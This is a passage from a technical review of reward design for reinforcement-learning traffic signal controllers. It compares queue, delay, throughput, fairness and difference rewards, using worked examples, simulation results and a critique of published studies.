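Kanis and colleagues disagreed with Zheng and colleagues about the state. LIT's vehicle count does not distinguish standing cars from approaching ones. In theory, that is enough when traffic arrives steadily, but city traffic tends to arrive in clusters. Kanis and colleagues count standing and approaching vehicles separately and add the average distance of those approaching. They tested this state on each of five junctions in Hangzhou after training on the other four. At one junction, average travel time in the test hour was 422 seconds with LIT's state and 151 with theirs. At another it was 842 seconds with LIT's state and 107 with theirs, and at a quieter junction it was 73 and 65. They ran each experiment once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the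 larger differences suggest that the right reward helps little when the state leaves out information the agent needs.

Li, Zeng and Yu (2025), in *Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, use queue length mainly to prevent severe congestion across a region where one agent adjusts all the signals. A road with fewer than 10 queued vehicles adds no penalty. Between 10 and 25, each queued vehicle adds 1, and above 25, every queued vehicle on the road adds 10. Two roads with 20 vehicles each therefore give a penalty of 40, while one with 30 and another with 9 give 300, even though the second pair holds one vehicle fewer. In a scenario with mainly west-to-east traffic, the reward ignores queues in the opposite direction. These choices may suit congestion control, but the penalty is no longer proportional to the summed queue, so minimising it doesn't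 necessarily minimise total waiting.

Li and colleagues trained the agent once with this reward alone and once with an added penalty for total travel time. With the queue reward alone, no queue reached 40 vehicles, whereas queues repeatedly exceeded 50 under fixed timings. With the travel-time penalty, queues were similar and average travel time fell to 63 per cent of its level under fixed timings. Li and colleagues give no travel time for the queue reward alone, so the experiment cannot show whether the penalty helped. A related paper, *Robust Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Regional Traffic Signal Control Under Demand Fluctuations* (2025), leaves out the travel-time penalty but still aims to minimise total travel time, so it relies on the thresholded queue reward to reduce both queues and travel time.

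## The trade between throughput and waiting time

When a junction has capacity to spare, every controller that eventually lets everyone through has the same throughput, because vehicles leave as fast as they arrive. Throughput therefore cannot distinguish between these controllers, even though drivers may wait much longer under one than under another.

### Same throughput, different delay

Suppose two one-way, single-lane roads cross. A standing queue on either road discharges at 1,800 vehicles an hour, or one every two seconds. The main road carries 900 vehicles an hour and the side road 300. The signal loses 10 seconds per cycle, 5 at each change of phase, and splits the remaining time three to one between the roads, in proportion to their traffic.

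If vehicles arrive at even intervals and the queue clears on every green, the average delay on each road is

d = C · (1 − g/C)² / [2 · (1 − q/S)]

where C is the cycle length, g the green time, q the arrival rate and S the saturation flow. Engineers call this uniform delay, and the University of Idaho's *Maximum Green Time, Cycle Length, and Delay* considers it a reasonable estimate in light or moderate traffic. With a 60-second cycle, it comes to 8.4 seconds on the main road and 22.6 on the side road, or 12.0 for the average driver. With a 120-second cycle, the figures are 11.7 and 42.8, and the average is 19.5. The junction serves 1,200 vehicles an hour either way.

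Real vehicles arrive irregularly, so some cycles bring more of them than the green can serve. Rouphail, Tarko and Li, in *Traffic Flow at Signalized Intersections*, give the two terms that Webster added to the formula above to allow for this:

+ x² / [2q · (1 − x)] − 0.65 · (C/q²)^(1/3) · x^(2 + 5g/C)

Here x is the degree of saturation and q is in vehicles per second. The first of these terms is the extra delay from random arrivals, and the other is a correction that Webster fitted to simulations. The table applies both versions to the example.

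| Cycle | Capacity (vehicles an hour) | Throughput (vehicles an hour) | Average delay, even arrivals | Average delay, Webster's full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 1,350 | 1,200 | 9.7 s | 27 s |
| 60 s | 1,500 | 1,200 | 12.0 s | 18 s |
| 120 s | 1,650 | 1,200 | 19.5 s | 23 s |

The 40-second cycle has too little spare capacity to absorb random surges, while the 120-second cycle keeps drivers at red for longer than necessary. Webster's formula for the best cycle, which appears in the University of Idaho's *Cycle Length Determination*, is

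C₀ = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

where L is the total lost time per cycle and Y adds up each phase's busiest flow as a fraction of saturation flow. For this junction, it gives (15 + 5) / (1 − 2/3), or 60 seconds. The simplified formula from Wei and colleagues gives only 30 seconds, which is the shortest cycle that could carry the traffic if it arrived perfectly evenly.

A throughput reward does contain a little information about delay. By Little's law, about 4 vehicles are held up at any moment under the 60-second cycle and 6.5 under the 120-second cycle (assuming even arrivals), so after an hour the longer cycle has served two or three fewer vehicles. With γ = 0.99 and a decision every 5 seconds, discounting also reduces the reward for a vehicle that leaves 7.5 seconds later by about 1.5 per cent. But if arrivals are random, the hourly total typically varies by about 35 vehicles, so an agent would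 need a lot of experience to detect either effect.

### Starvation on the side road

Now suppose the main road always has a queue. A permanent green there discharges 1,800 vehicles an hour. A 120-second cycle that serves both roads discharges at most 1,650, because each cycle loses 10 seconds. An agent that maximises throughput alone will therefore leave the side road on red indefinitely. This is called starvation, where a low-traffic movement gets no green for very long periods because serving it earns little reward. The side road's queue grows by five vehicles a minute without reducing the agent's reward.

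Even if the main road is a little below saturation, a throughput reward can favour very long waits. With 1,400 vehicles an hour on the main road and 300 on the side road, the junction needs a cycle of at least 180 seconds to serve every vehicle, but a ten-minute cycle would have the same long-run throughput. *Beyond static snapshots* says it is well documented that throughput rewards lead to the neglect of side streets, and Cabrejas Egea and colleagues found that a throughput reward failed at their Greater Manchester junction.

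Replacing throughput with queue length does not remove the problem at a saturated junction. The queue is roughly arrivals minus departures, and the agent controls only departures. Letting n cars out of the side road and returning to the main road takes 10 seconds of lost time plus 2 seconds per car. The main road could have discharged n + 5 cars in that time, so the total queue is five cars longer than if the main road had stayed green, whatever the value of n.

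A queue reward favours sensible cycle lengths below saturation, but it starves the side road of green time for as long as the main road stays saturated. The agent is optimising its reward correctly, because this policy minimises average travel time, so a city that objects to the policy cares about something besides that average.

Proofs about throughput don't rule out such waits either. Max pressure is a hand-written control rule that gives green to the phase with the highest pressure. It is "throughput-optimal", which *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains to mean that it keeps the average total queue from growing without limit whenever any controller could. The proof assumes unlimited room for queues and does not apply when demand exceeds capacity. It also does not limit any individual driver's wait. *Distributed Traffic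 Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (2012), an early proof of this kind for traffic signals, leaves it to future work to ensure that each flow gets green within a set interval.

### Linear and squared penalties on waiting

An agent has more reason to serve the side road if the penalty for each driver grows with the time that driver has already waited. Compare ten cars that wait 10 seconds each with one car that waits 100 seconds. A queue reward penalises both cases equally, by 100 in total. Under a reward based on accumulated waiting time, a car that waits w seconds instead adds

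1 + 2 + 3 + … + w = w(w + 1)/2

The ten short waits now cost 550 and the single long one costs 5,050.

At the saturated junction, this changes the comparison between n side-road cars and n + 5 main-road cars, because each car now counts in proportion to its wait. Serving the side road becomes worthwhile roughly when

n · (wait on the side road) > (n + 5) · (wait on the main road)

Five side-road cars would get their green once they had waited about twice as long as the main-road cars, so they would not wait indefinitely.

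Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, make the strength of this effect adjustable. In each second, a car that has waited d seconds adds 1 + α(2d − 1) to the penalty, so a complete wait of w seconds costs

w + αw²

With α = 0, this is the queue reward. With α = 2, the ten short waits cost 2,100 and the long one 20,100.

They trained agents with both settings on a simulated junction where a major road had steady traffic and a minor road had bursts. The agent with α = 2 had a much lower maximum wait and 95th percentile, the wait that only one driver in twenty exceeds. In a separate test against max pressure and a rule-based controller, it had the lowest maximum wait on the major road. On the minor road, it and max pressure did best. The rule-based controller let more major-road drivers through without waiting, but others waited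 far longer.

This protection depends on each car's measured waiting time continuing to rise for as long as the car waits. With SUMO's default 100-second window, a driver held for ten minutes would add no more to the penalty each second than one held for 100 seconds. Raeis and Leon-Garcia also propose a way to estimate waits from queue counts alone, which would suit junctions whose sensors can't follow individual cars. But their procedure resets the estimate at every change of phase, so if a car fails to get through on its green, the total no longer includes its earlier wait. This happens most often at oversaturated junctions.

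### Squared queues and the longest wait

Penalizing the square of the queue on each road requires only vehicle counts, but it is better suited to preventing very long queues than very long waits. One more car raises the penalty by 81 if it joins a queue of 40, but only by 7 if it joins a queue of 3. This helps a side road once its queue is long, but does little for the first few drivers in it. At 300 arrivals an hour, a side road would take eight minutes to build up a queue of 40 cars, and a quiet residential street might never reach that length.

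A penalty on the longest wait protects the lone driver directly. *DeCoR* (2026), which designs street layouts and signal timings together, starts from a penalty that multiplies the longest current wait by the total queue. Suppose 20 cars on the main road have waited 5 seconds each and one on the side road has waited 100. Without the side-road car, the penalty would fall from 2,100 to 100, while the sum of waits would fall only from 200 to 100. Compared with this basic penalty, a steeper linear version reduced the longest vehicle wait by 21.6 per cent and a steeper exponential version reduced it by 31.8 per cent.

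However, one vehicle can dominate the reward. If a camera mistakes a parked van for a waiting one, the van's recorded wait keeps growing whatever the signal does. The agent could then learn to favour the van's approach to the junction for no benefit, or receive such large penalties that it learns little about the other drivers.

### Maximum red times

A designer can also set a maximum red time in the controller, so that the agent cannot starve a movement even when doing so would earn more reward. This guarantees each movement a green, but the green may be too short to clear the queue. Suppose the side road must get at least one green every 120 seconds. If ten cars arrive there per cycle and a 10-second green lets only five out, the queue keeps growing and drivers at the back wait through several reds. Serving all ten takes 20 seconds. Phase changes take another 10, which leaves the main road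 with 90 seconds of green per cycle. It then discharges 1,350 vehicles an hour, compared with 1,800 under continuous green. The side road discharges 300 an hour, so total throughput falls by 150 vehicles an hour because of the time lost to phase changes.

Al Asif and colleagues describe two ways to add such a guarantee to max pressure. The first is a fixed cycle order, which drivers find more predictable but which generally gives higher average delay than free choice of phase. The second allows free choice until a phase has gone unserved for a set number of decisions, then forces that phase. In simulation, the second method gave less delay than a fixed order and reduced the very long waits that free choice can cause.

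In Alsaqabi's Kuwait study, the fixed phase order and 60-second maximum green already ensure that no phase stays off for more than 192 seconds. This limit matters because the study's reward, which weighs throughput against queues and waiting, cannot go below −100. Once congestion is bad enough to reach that floor, further waiting does not lower the agent's reward.

### Balance between movements

Green time can also concentrate on busy movements when the reward is average delay. A second of green on a three-lane approach with a queue releases about three times as many cars as a second on a one-lane approach, so it usually reduces the average more. Lee, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Effects analysis of reward functions on reinforcement learning for traffic signal control*, compared three rewards in simulations of two junctions in Seoul, Daechi Station and Dogok Station. Their baseline reward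 was 1 if average delay had fallen since the previous decision and 0 otherwise. The next version weighted each movement by its traffic per lane instead of its total traffic. The last version also rewarded a more even distribution of delay, which they measured by its entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₈ p₁ + p₂ log₈ p₂ + … + p₈ log₈ p₈)

Here p₁ to p₈ are the eight movements' shares of total delay. H is 1 if all the shares are equal and 0 if one movement has all the delay.

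Under the baseline reward, green time at Daechi went mainly to two busy through movements, while queues grew on three quieter ones. At Dogok in heavy traffic, the average queue was 114 metres with a standard deviation of 61. The per-lane version reduced these to 77 and 22 metres, and adding entropy reduced them to 71 and 18. Both revised rewards raised throughput by 10.2 per cent over fixed timings, compared with 9.0 per cent for the baseline. The revised rewards therefore improved both balance and throughput, which suggests that the baseline agent hadn't found a particularly good policy even by its own measure.

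These differences depended on a short minimum green. With the junctions' real minimum of 40 seconds for through traffic, the three rewards performed within 3 per cent of each other, so Lee and colleagues lowered the minimum to 20 seconds to compare them. At a junction with long minimum greens, the choice of reward may matter much less than it did in the simulation.

Two roads can also have equal shares of total delay while their drivers are treated unequally. In the worked example with a 60-second cycle, the main road has 53 per cent of the total delay and the side road 47 per cent. The entropy, adapted to two movements, would be 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. Yet the average side-road driver is delayed 2.7 times as long as the average main-road driver.

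Other designs penalise the variance of queue lengths. *Random Ensemble Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2022) includes this penalty to avoid sacrificing the vehicles waiting in one direction. But an agent can reduce the variance by lengthening the short queue as well as by shortening the long one. If ten cars stand on the main road and one on the side road, the penalty also favours the main road, even if the single car has waited five minutes.

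Raeis and Leon-Garcia balance throughput instead. Their second reward is the negative of the queue length, minus a penalty on the accumulated gap between the two roads' weighted throughputs. Each road's throughput is divided by a weight that the designer sets, and the gap accumulates only while both roads have traffic. They tested this reward with surges of traffic on the minor road. Under max pressure, the major road's throughput dropped whenever a surge arrived, while under the balanced reward it stayed stable. The fairness term protected the major road in this case because the designers had given it a weight of 1.5 and the minor road a weight of 1.

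### How much fairness costs

Researchers measure fairness in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Raeis and Leon-Garcia use Jain's index,

J = (sum of waits)² / (number of drivers × sum of squared waits)

which is 1 when everyone waits equally long. As they acknowledge, a high value isn't necessarily good: it is 1 if all drivers wait 10 seconds and also if all wait 100. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential*, build an equity factor into the reward and judge the result by the spread of travel times.

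In an early experiment, *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared a standard agent with one trained to keep waits similar across the eight lanes of a simulated junction. Over 20 runs, the second agent made waits much more even, and its average waiting time was only 1.5 per cent longer (427.05 simulation steps, against 420.72).

Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) found in *FairSCOSCA* that taking waits into account could also improve efficiency. They simulated an afternoon peak on a main road with five signalised junctions in Esslingen, Germany. None of their controllers learns from a reward, but the comparison involves the same trade between throughput and waiting time. They built a controller on the published principles of SCOOT and SCATS, then tested two additions. One gives a busy phase less extra green when vehicles on the opposing roads have built up long waits. The other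 shortens the current green if a vehicle arrives at a red light with a long time left, and returns the lost seconds in the next cycle.

| Controller | Vehicles served | Average delay (s) | Maximum delay (s) | Gini coefficient of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 7,462 | 325 | 2,677 | 0.641 |
| Max pressure | 10,438 | 145 | 1,247 | 0.577 |
| SCOOT/SCATS principles | 12,135 | 127 | 878 | 0.509 |
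| The same, with accumulated waits | 12,470 | 114 | 852 | 0.499 |
| The same, with early end of green | 12,191 | 129 | 808 | 0.496 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all drivers have the same delay and approaches 1 if a few drivers have nearly all the delay. Adding accumulated waits increased throughput by 2.8 per cent and reduced average delay by 10 per cent. Maximum delay also fell by 26 seconds, but this is less convincing because maximum delay typically varied by about 300 seconds between runs.

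The effect on side roads is also unclear. Median delay fell from 138 to 129 seconds for drivers who started on side roads and from 115 to 98 seconds for those who started on the main road, so the gap widened. A separate breakdown in the same paper shows the gap in average delay narrowing from 6 seconds to 2, but it also shows average delay rising for both groups, which is hard to reconcile with the overall fall in delay.

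The largest differences are between the older methods. Riehl and colleagues attribute the relative fairness of SCOOT and SCATS to their use of degree of saturation. A phase that already gets a lot of green has a lower degree of saturation, so it gets lower priority for additional green time. Max pressure has no such feedback and can leave a phase with a short queue almost unserved.

Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, measured starvation directly, as the longest continuous period in which the average wait on any approach stayed above 60 seconds. They simulated 18 junctions in Colorado Springs without signals, where learning agents drove robot vehicles. With 90 per cent robot vehicles and a reward that penalised the variance of queues, the longest period was 139.5 seconds, 63 per cent shorter than under an earlier learned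 method with no fairness term. The agents also received new information about possible collisions and a penalty for risky moves, so the variance penalty may account for only part of the improvement.

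## Choosing a single measure: experiments at one junction

*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) reviews studies that reward signal agents for reducing delay, queue length and waiting time, and for raising throughput and speed. We can't tell from their results which measure works best, because the studies also differ in junction, traffic, sensors and learning method. To compare the measures fairly, an experiment must change only the reward.

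### The Greater Manchester experiment

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues ran such a comparison on a SUMO model of their Greater Manchester junction, calibrated with three and a half months of flow and journey-time data from cameras at the site. Every agent used the same neural network and discount factor, 0.8. Each agent observed how full each lane's detection area had been and which lights had been green over the previous 12 seconds. It could give green to the main road or to the side roads and, once the minimum green had passed, extend the green by 0.6 seconds at a time, with no upper limit.

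For each reward, they trained ten agents on half-hour episodes that grew steadily busier. They tested each agent 100 times at each of three demand levels: 1,714, 2,117 and 2,400 vehicles an hour. The middle level is close to the junction's observed peak, and they describe the highest as slightly more than the junction can currently serve. They then kept the best of the ten agents for each reward.

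| Reward or controller | Average stopped time at 1,714 vehicles an hour (s) | At 2,117 (s) | At 2,400 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, adjusted by demand | 6.13 | 8.22 | 14.33 |
| Average speed | 6.24 | 8.61 | 14.95 |
| Time lost (delay) | 6.79 | 9.23 | 15.84 |
| Queue length | 6.59 | 8.97 | 16.21 |
| Time lost, adjusted by demand | 6.59 | 8.97 | 16.21 |
| Queue length, squared | 6.35 | 8.56 | 16.22 |
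| Stopped time, adjusted by demand | 6.70 | 9.60 | 17.68 |
| Change in queue length | 6.47 | 8.96 | 18.87 |
| Change in time lost | 8.27 | 13.48 | 22.54 |
| Stopped time | 6.64 | 11.88 | 26.27 |
| Change in stopped time | 7.15 | 16.59 | 29.21 |
| Throughput | 28.02 | 51.16 | 55.72 |
| Longest queue first (no learning) | 6.32 | 9.51 | 21.33 |
| Vehicle actuation (no learning) | 8.70 | 14.76 | 27.90 |

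Average speed multiplied by an estimate of demand gave the shortest waits at every level of demand. At the highest level, waits were about half as long as under System D, a common British vehicle-actuation algorithm. Throughput did far worse than anything else, as expected of a reward that gives the agent little reason to serve a quiet side road.

In light traffic, the choice of reward hardly mattered. Nine of the twelve rewards gave results within 0.7 seconds of each other, and a simple rule that always serves the longest queue beat all but the two speed rewards. That rule fell behind in heavy traffic because it changed phase too often and lost time at each change.

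The better agents probably served nearly all the traffic even at the highest demand level, since the average wait was only 14 seconds. If a junction can serve only 95 per cent of a demand of 2,400 vehicles an hour, 60 extra vehicles are queuing after half an hour, which adds about 45 seconds to the average wait. The results therefore give little guidance for a junction that stays oversaturated for hours.

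### How far to trust the ranking

At the highest demand, a typical agent's average wait varied by about 5 seconds from one test run to the next, so the mean of 100 runs is uncertain by about half a second. Chance could easily explain the gap between the two speed rewards, but not the gap between either of them and the stopped-time reward, at least for the particular agents tested.

Another agent trained with the same reward might have done much better or worse, and keeping only the best of ten hides that variation. Suppose agents trained with one reward average 18 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1, and agents trained with another average 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 4. The best of ten will typically score about 16.5 under the first reward and 13.8 under the second, so the reward that is worse on average looks better. A city could reasonably train ten agents and install the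 best, but it should test that agent again on fresh traffic, because the results used to choose it are biased in its favour.

The table also contains an error. Queue length and demand-adjusted time lost have identical averages and standard deviations at all three demand levels. The figures probably belong to queue length, because the paper's text describes the queue reward as marginally better than the squared version at high demand, which matches their averages of 16.21 and 16.22. The true results for demand-adjusted time lost are therefore unknown.

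The simulation also left out the junction's pedestrian phase, which Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020) added in a follow-up, *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*.

### Why rewarding stopped time did not minimise it

The researchers scored every agent on stopped time. Agents rewarded for speed or queue length kept drivers stopped for less time than the agent rewarded for stopped time itself. The researchers suggest that stopped time suits the learning method less well because it accumulates between decisions, whereas queue length and speed are measured at a single moment.

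The time between decisions matters here because it varies. An extension lasts 0.6 seconds, but a change of phase also includes the yellow, the all-red and the next minimum green. Suppose that a change takes 12 seconds and that ten cars are stopped throughout. The stopped-time reward for the change is −120. If the agent instead extends the green 20 times, the cars are stopped for the same 12 seconds, but the discount factor of 0.8 applies at every decision, so the rewards sum to only about −30. The stopped-time reward therefore strongly favours putting off the change. A queue reward has the opposite bias, at −10 for the change and about −49 for the 20 extensions. That bias may have helped, since the discount factor otherwise gives very little weight to later rewards. A reward ten extensions (6 seconds) away counts only 11 per cent as much as an immediate one.

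This can't be the whole explanation, because time lost accumulates over the same intervals and did about as well as queue length. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues also point out that stopped time ignores vehicles creeping forward in congestion, but queue length ignores them too.

Third, the program may not have measured the reward as the paper defines it. The paper defines the reward as waiting time since the last decision, but also describes it as scaling with individual waiting times, which fits a timer for each vehicle that keeps running across decisions. Such a timer penalises long waits disproportionately, so the agent would not have been minimising the average wait.

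A small student project shows how much the way delay is timed can matter. In *Exploring the effects of different reward functions on the TSCA learning process*, Kristensen (2019) found that a queue reward did better than two delay rewards, but later discovered that the delay timer reset whenever a car moved up one place. Kristensen believes that one agent earned large rewards by flickering the green light, which moved the queue forward slightly and reset its recorded delay. Kristensen did only one training run for each reward.

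### What adjusting for demand changes

At 2,400 vehicles an hour, dividing the stopped-time reward by estimated demand cut the average wait from 26.27 to 17.68 seconds. This is puzzling if demand is constant, because dividing every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) is best, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes.

The adjustment must therefore have helped the agent learn. Penalties are much larger in heavy traffic than in light traffic, and a network trained on both can end up fitting mainly the largest values. But the highest demand tested was only 1.4 times the lowest, so dividing the penalties by demand evens them out only slightly. The size of the improvement suggests that overall reward scale, or luck in training, had a large effect on these results.

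When demand varies during a run, the adjustment also changes the goal. If demand doubles from 1,200 to 2,400 vehicles an hour, a second of waiting counts half as much in the busy period as in the quiet one. This does not suit a city that wants to minimise total waiting over the day. Multiplying average speed by demand has the opposite effect, which is more useful because it restores some of the information about traffic volume that an average leaves out.

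### What a difference reward optimises

To see what a difference reward optimises, let M₀ be the queue, or any other measure that the agent should reduce, at the start, M₁ its value after the first decision, and so on. Without discounting, the difference rewards add up to

(M₀ − M₁) + (M₁ − M₂) + … + (Mₙ₋₁ − Mₙ) = M₀ − Mₙ

When the reward is the reduction in queue length after each decision, the total depends only on the first and last queue lengths. Suppose 12 cars are queuing at the start. With one controller, the queue lengths after three successive decisions are 6, 0 and 0, and with another they are 12, 6 and 0. Both controllers receive a total reward of 12, although drivers wait much longer under the second.

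With a discount factor below 1, the terms no longer cancel completely. Under the level reward, which is minus the measure itself, the discounted penalty is

P = M₁ + γM₂ + γ²M₃ + …

Collecting terms in the discounted sum of the difference rewards gives

(M₀ − M₁) + γ(M₁ − M₂) + γ²(M₂ − M₃) + … = M₀ − (1 − γ)P

The agent cannot change M₀, and 1 − γ is a positive constant, so the policy with the smallest P is best under both rewards. In the example with γ = 0.9, the two controllers' level penalties are 6 and 17.4, and their difference rewards add up to 11.4 and 10.26. The first controller does better under both rewards, but the gap under the difference reward is a tenth as large.

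The equation assumes that the run continues indefinitely. If the run stops after n decisions, the right-hand side has an extra term, −γⁿMₙ. With γ = 0.8, this term is negligible after 50 decisions. With γ = 0.99, it still gives the final queue a weight of 13 per cent after 200 decisions, so the two rankings could differ slightly.

This is a special case of a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They showed that adding a term of the form

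γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever function Φ is. This is called potential-based shaping. A difference reward is the level reward multiplied by 1 − γ, plus a shaping term with Φ = −M.

The result holds even though a signal agent rarely sees the full state of the traffic. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that the cancellation happens in every individual run, so it doesn't depend on how much the agent observes.

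### Two meanings of "change in cumulative waiting time"

A designer still has to check what the measure includes. *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020) adds up the waiting times of the vehicles currently on the approaches, so the total falls whenever a vehicle leaves. *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) and, by default, SUMO-RL use the same kind of total. By the derivation above, this reward ranks policies the same way as a penalty on accumulated waits, which penalizes one long wait more than several short ones.

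Liang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Light Control in Vehicular Networks*, instead add up the waiting time of every vehicle observed since the start, including those that have left, so the total never falls. Its change over a cycle is the waiting done during that cycle, which equals the queue length summed over every second. Despite its name, this reward therefore behaves like a level reward on queue length and gives no extra weight to long waits. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues cite it as the origin of their change-in-stopped-time reward, although theirs, unlike this one, can be positive.

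### Why difference rewards can still do badly

In Manchester, at the highest demand, the average wait was 22.54 seconds when agents were rewarded on the change in time lost and 15.84 seconds when they were rewarded on time lost itself. The two rewards have the same best policy, so the gap must come from how well the agents learned.

One likely cause is that the difference reward has a small signal relative to its noise. With γ = 0.8, it shrinks the gap between good and bad policies to a fifth of its size under the level reward, but it still falls by five when five cars happen to join the queue. The agent gets those five back when the cars leave, so the noise does no harm once the agent has learned that a long queue now means more reward later. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the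 agent's initial value estimates. An agent that starts without suitable estimates has to learn them from experience.

It can only do so if it can observe the measure. The Manchester agents saw how full the lanes were, which is a fair guide to queue length but a poor one to waiting time. If five cars leave after waiting 10 seconds each, the total accumulated wait falls by 50 seconds. If they leave after waiting a minute each, it falls by 300 seconds, though the junction may look the same to the agent in both cases.

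Uneven intervals between decisions add to the problem when the program counts only the time since the last decision. If ten cars stand through a 12-second change and then a 0.6-second extension, their total counted stopped time falls from 120 seconds to 6, and the agent receives a reward of 114 although nothing has improved.

This would explain why rewarding the change in queue length worked almost exactly as well as rewarding queue length itself at the two lower demand levels, while the other two difference rewards did badly. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A researcher could do so by adding the current value of the measure to what the agent observes and making every interval equally long.

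Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that shaping can also help or hinder learning. They trained agents that could see only nearby squares to cross small mazes. In a maze with lava, shaping based on the shortest walkable route sped up learning, while shaping based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit. In another maze, some agents with the route-based shaping got stuck in loops and never learned the task, even though the shaping left the best policy essentially unchanged.

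### Studies in which difference rewards worked

Genders and Razavi (2016), in *Using a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent for Traffic Signal Control*, rewarded the change in cumulative delay, with γ = 0.95. Their agent observed the position and speed of vehicles within 75 metres of the junction. Its cumulative delay was 82 per cent lower than that of a simpler agent that received only queue counts, and its average travel time was 157 seconds rather than 197. Both agents had the same reward, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn from the change in delay, but not that this reward is better than another. The better agent also had a larger network and a different training procedure, so its advantage can't be attributed to its observations alone.

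The reward was noisy after training, averaging −0.485 per action with a standard deviation of 59.6. Because the sum cancels, any controller that keeps delay from building up should average near zero, whether its drivers wait a short time or a long time. A reviewer therefore can't judge such an agent by its average reward and needs to see the waiting times.

*Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* reports the opposite of the Manchester result. An agent rewarded according to the change in waiting time averaged 4.4 seconds of waiting and served 656 vehicles. An agent rewarded according to waiting time itself averaged 320.1 seconds and served only 381. The objectives are too similar to explain such a large gap, so the second agent probably failed to learn. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of its rewards can be 100 times as large as a single reward, and a network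 with standard settings may fit such large values badly. Using the change in waiting time avoids this problem, which may be why it helped here and not in Manchester. The agents in this study also made decisions at regular 5-second intervals.

The same experiment somewhat supports rewarding speed. When all vehicles have equal weight, the "momentum" reward is their average speed. This reward gave an average travel time of 41.9 seconds, compared with 49.5 for queue length and 47.8 for the change in waiting time. However, waits were longer, at 16.7 seconds, and varied a lot across the three training seeds.

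### A 2025 comparison of waiting and queue rewards

*Reinforcement Learning Traffic Optimization for Smart Cities* (2025) compares a waiting-time reward, a queue reward and a weighted sum of both, at a single junction and at two neighbouring ones. The agent stores its estimates in a table instead of a neural network. Under the waiting-time reward, average waits fell from over 20 seconds to below 5 during training. Under the queue reward, queues eventually fell close to zero, but waits were longer and less stable. The weighted sum gave results between the other two on most measures.

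Taken at face value, this contradicts the Manchester study, where the queue reward gave shorter waits than the stopped-time reward. But the paper's summary describes results only in words such as "low" and "high", and some of these conflict with the text. For example, the summary lists the queue reward as having the lowest maximum queue, but the text reports a peak of nearly 800 vehicles under that reward and about 500 under the waiting-time reward. The paper also gives the mixture equal weights in one place, but weights of 0.99 on queue length and 0.01 on waiting time in another.

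The main finding is also hard to reconcile with how queue length and waiting time are related. If the program uses the same speed threshold for both measures, a controller cannot have a very low queue and a high total wait over the same period. The figures may mix early training with later performance, or the waiting time may include something other than time spent in the queue. Either way, the comparison is weak evidence for preferring waiting time to queue length.

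### Matching the measure to the junction

In light traffic, a designer can use whichever of queue length, speed or time lost the sensors measure most reliably, because the differences in Manchester were under a second. Near capacity, speed and queue length are the safest choices on present evidence. At a junction that stays oversaturated, none of these measures replaces a limit on how long a movement can stay red.

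The sensors must also cover enough of the queue. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Real-Time Traffic Signal Optimization*, Muresan (2021) varied the maximum number of queued vehicles an agent could detect in each lane. The reward was based on vehicles discharged and vehicles still queuing. With a limit of two, the agent never learned a stable policy and sometimes ignored long queues to keep serving the main street. With a limit of ten, average delay was 36.6 seconds, close to the 35.8 seconds with a limit of 80. Raising the limit beyond 20 brought almost no further benefit.

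| Sensors at the junction | Reward to try first | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Induction loops | Estimated queue length | Correct the count whenever the queue clears |
| Camera that counts standing vehicles | Queue length | Cover at least 10 vehicles per lane, and preferably 20 |
| Camera that measures speeds | Average speed, multiplied by demand if traffic varies | Check total delay as well |
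| Camera that tracks individual vehicles | Time lost, or a rising penalty on each wait if long waits matter most | Keep intervals equal, or discount by the second instead of by the decision |

If a designer prefers a difference reward, the change in queue length is the easiest to learn from, because the agent can usually see the queue. Training a second agent on the same measure itself, rather than its change, is a useful check. The two rewards have almost the same best policy, so if one agent performs much worse, the problem is in the training rather than the choice of measure. For a junction that feeds other signals, the designer should repeat the comparison on the whole network, where average speed in particular may no longer perform best.

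## Combining measures and setting their weights

Since each of these measures leaves out something a city cares about, designers often add several together, each multiplied by a weight:

R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

The agent still receives a single number, so the weights determine how much of one measure it should give up to improve another.

### Two early weighted sums

Van der Pol and Oliehoek (2016), in *Coordinated Deep Reinforcement Learners for Traffic Light Control*, combined waiting time, delay, emergency stops and the frequency of phase changes. They chose the weights by experiment and found that waiting time and delay needed high ones. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *IntelliLight*, used six terms:

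R = −0.25L − 0.25D − 0.25W − 5C + N + T

L is the queue length, and W is the total waiting time, where each vehicle's waiting time resets whenever it moves. D is the sum of 1 − (average speed / speed limit) over the incoming lanes. C is 1 if the agent has just changed phase and 0 otherwise. N is the number of vehicles that passed the junction since the last decision, and T is the total time those vehicles spent on the approach, in minutes.

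The plus sign on T is odd, because a driver who takes three minutes to get through adds more to the reward than one who takes 30 seconds. It may be meant to favour drivers held up for a long time. The agent still gains nothing by making a car wait, because a car that stands for three minutes lowers the reward by 9 points through the queue term alone.

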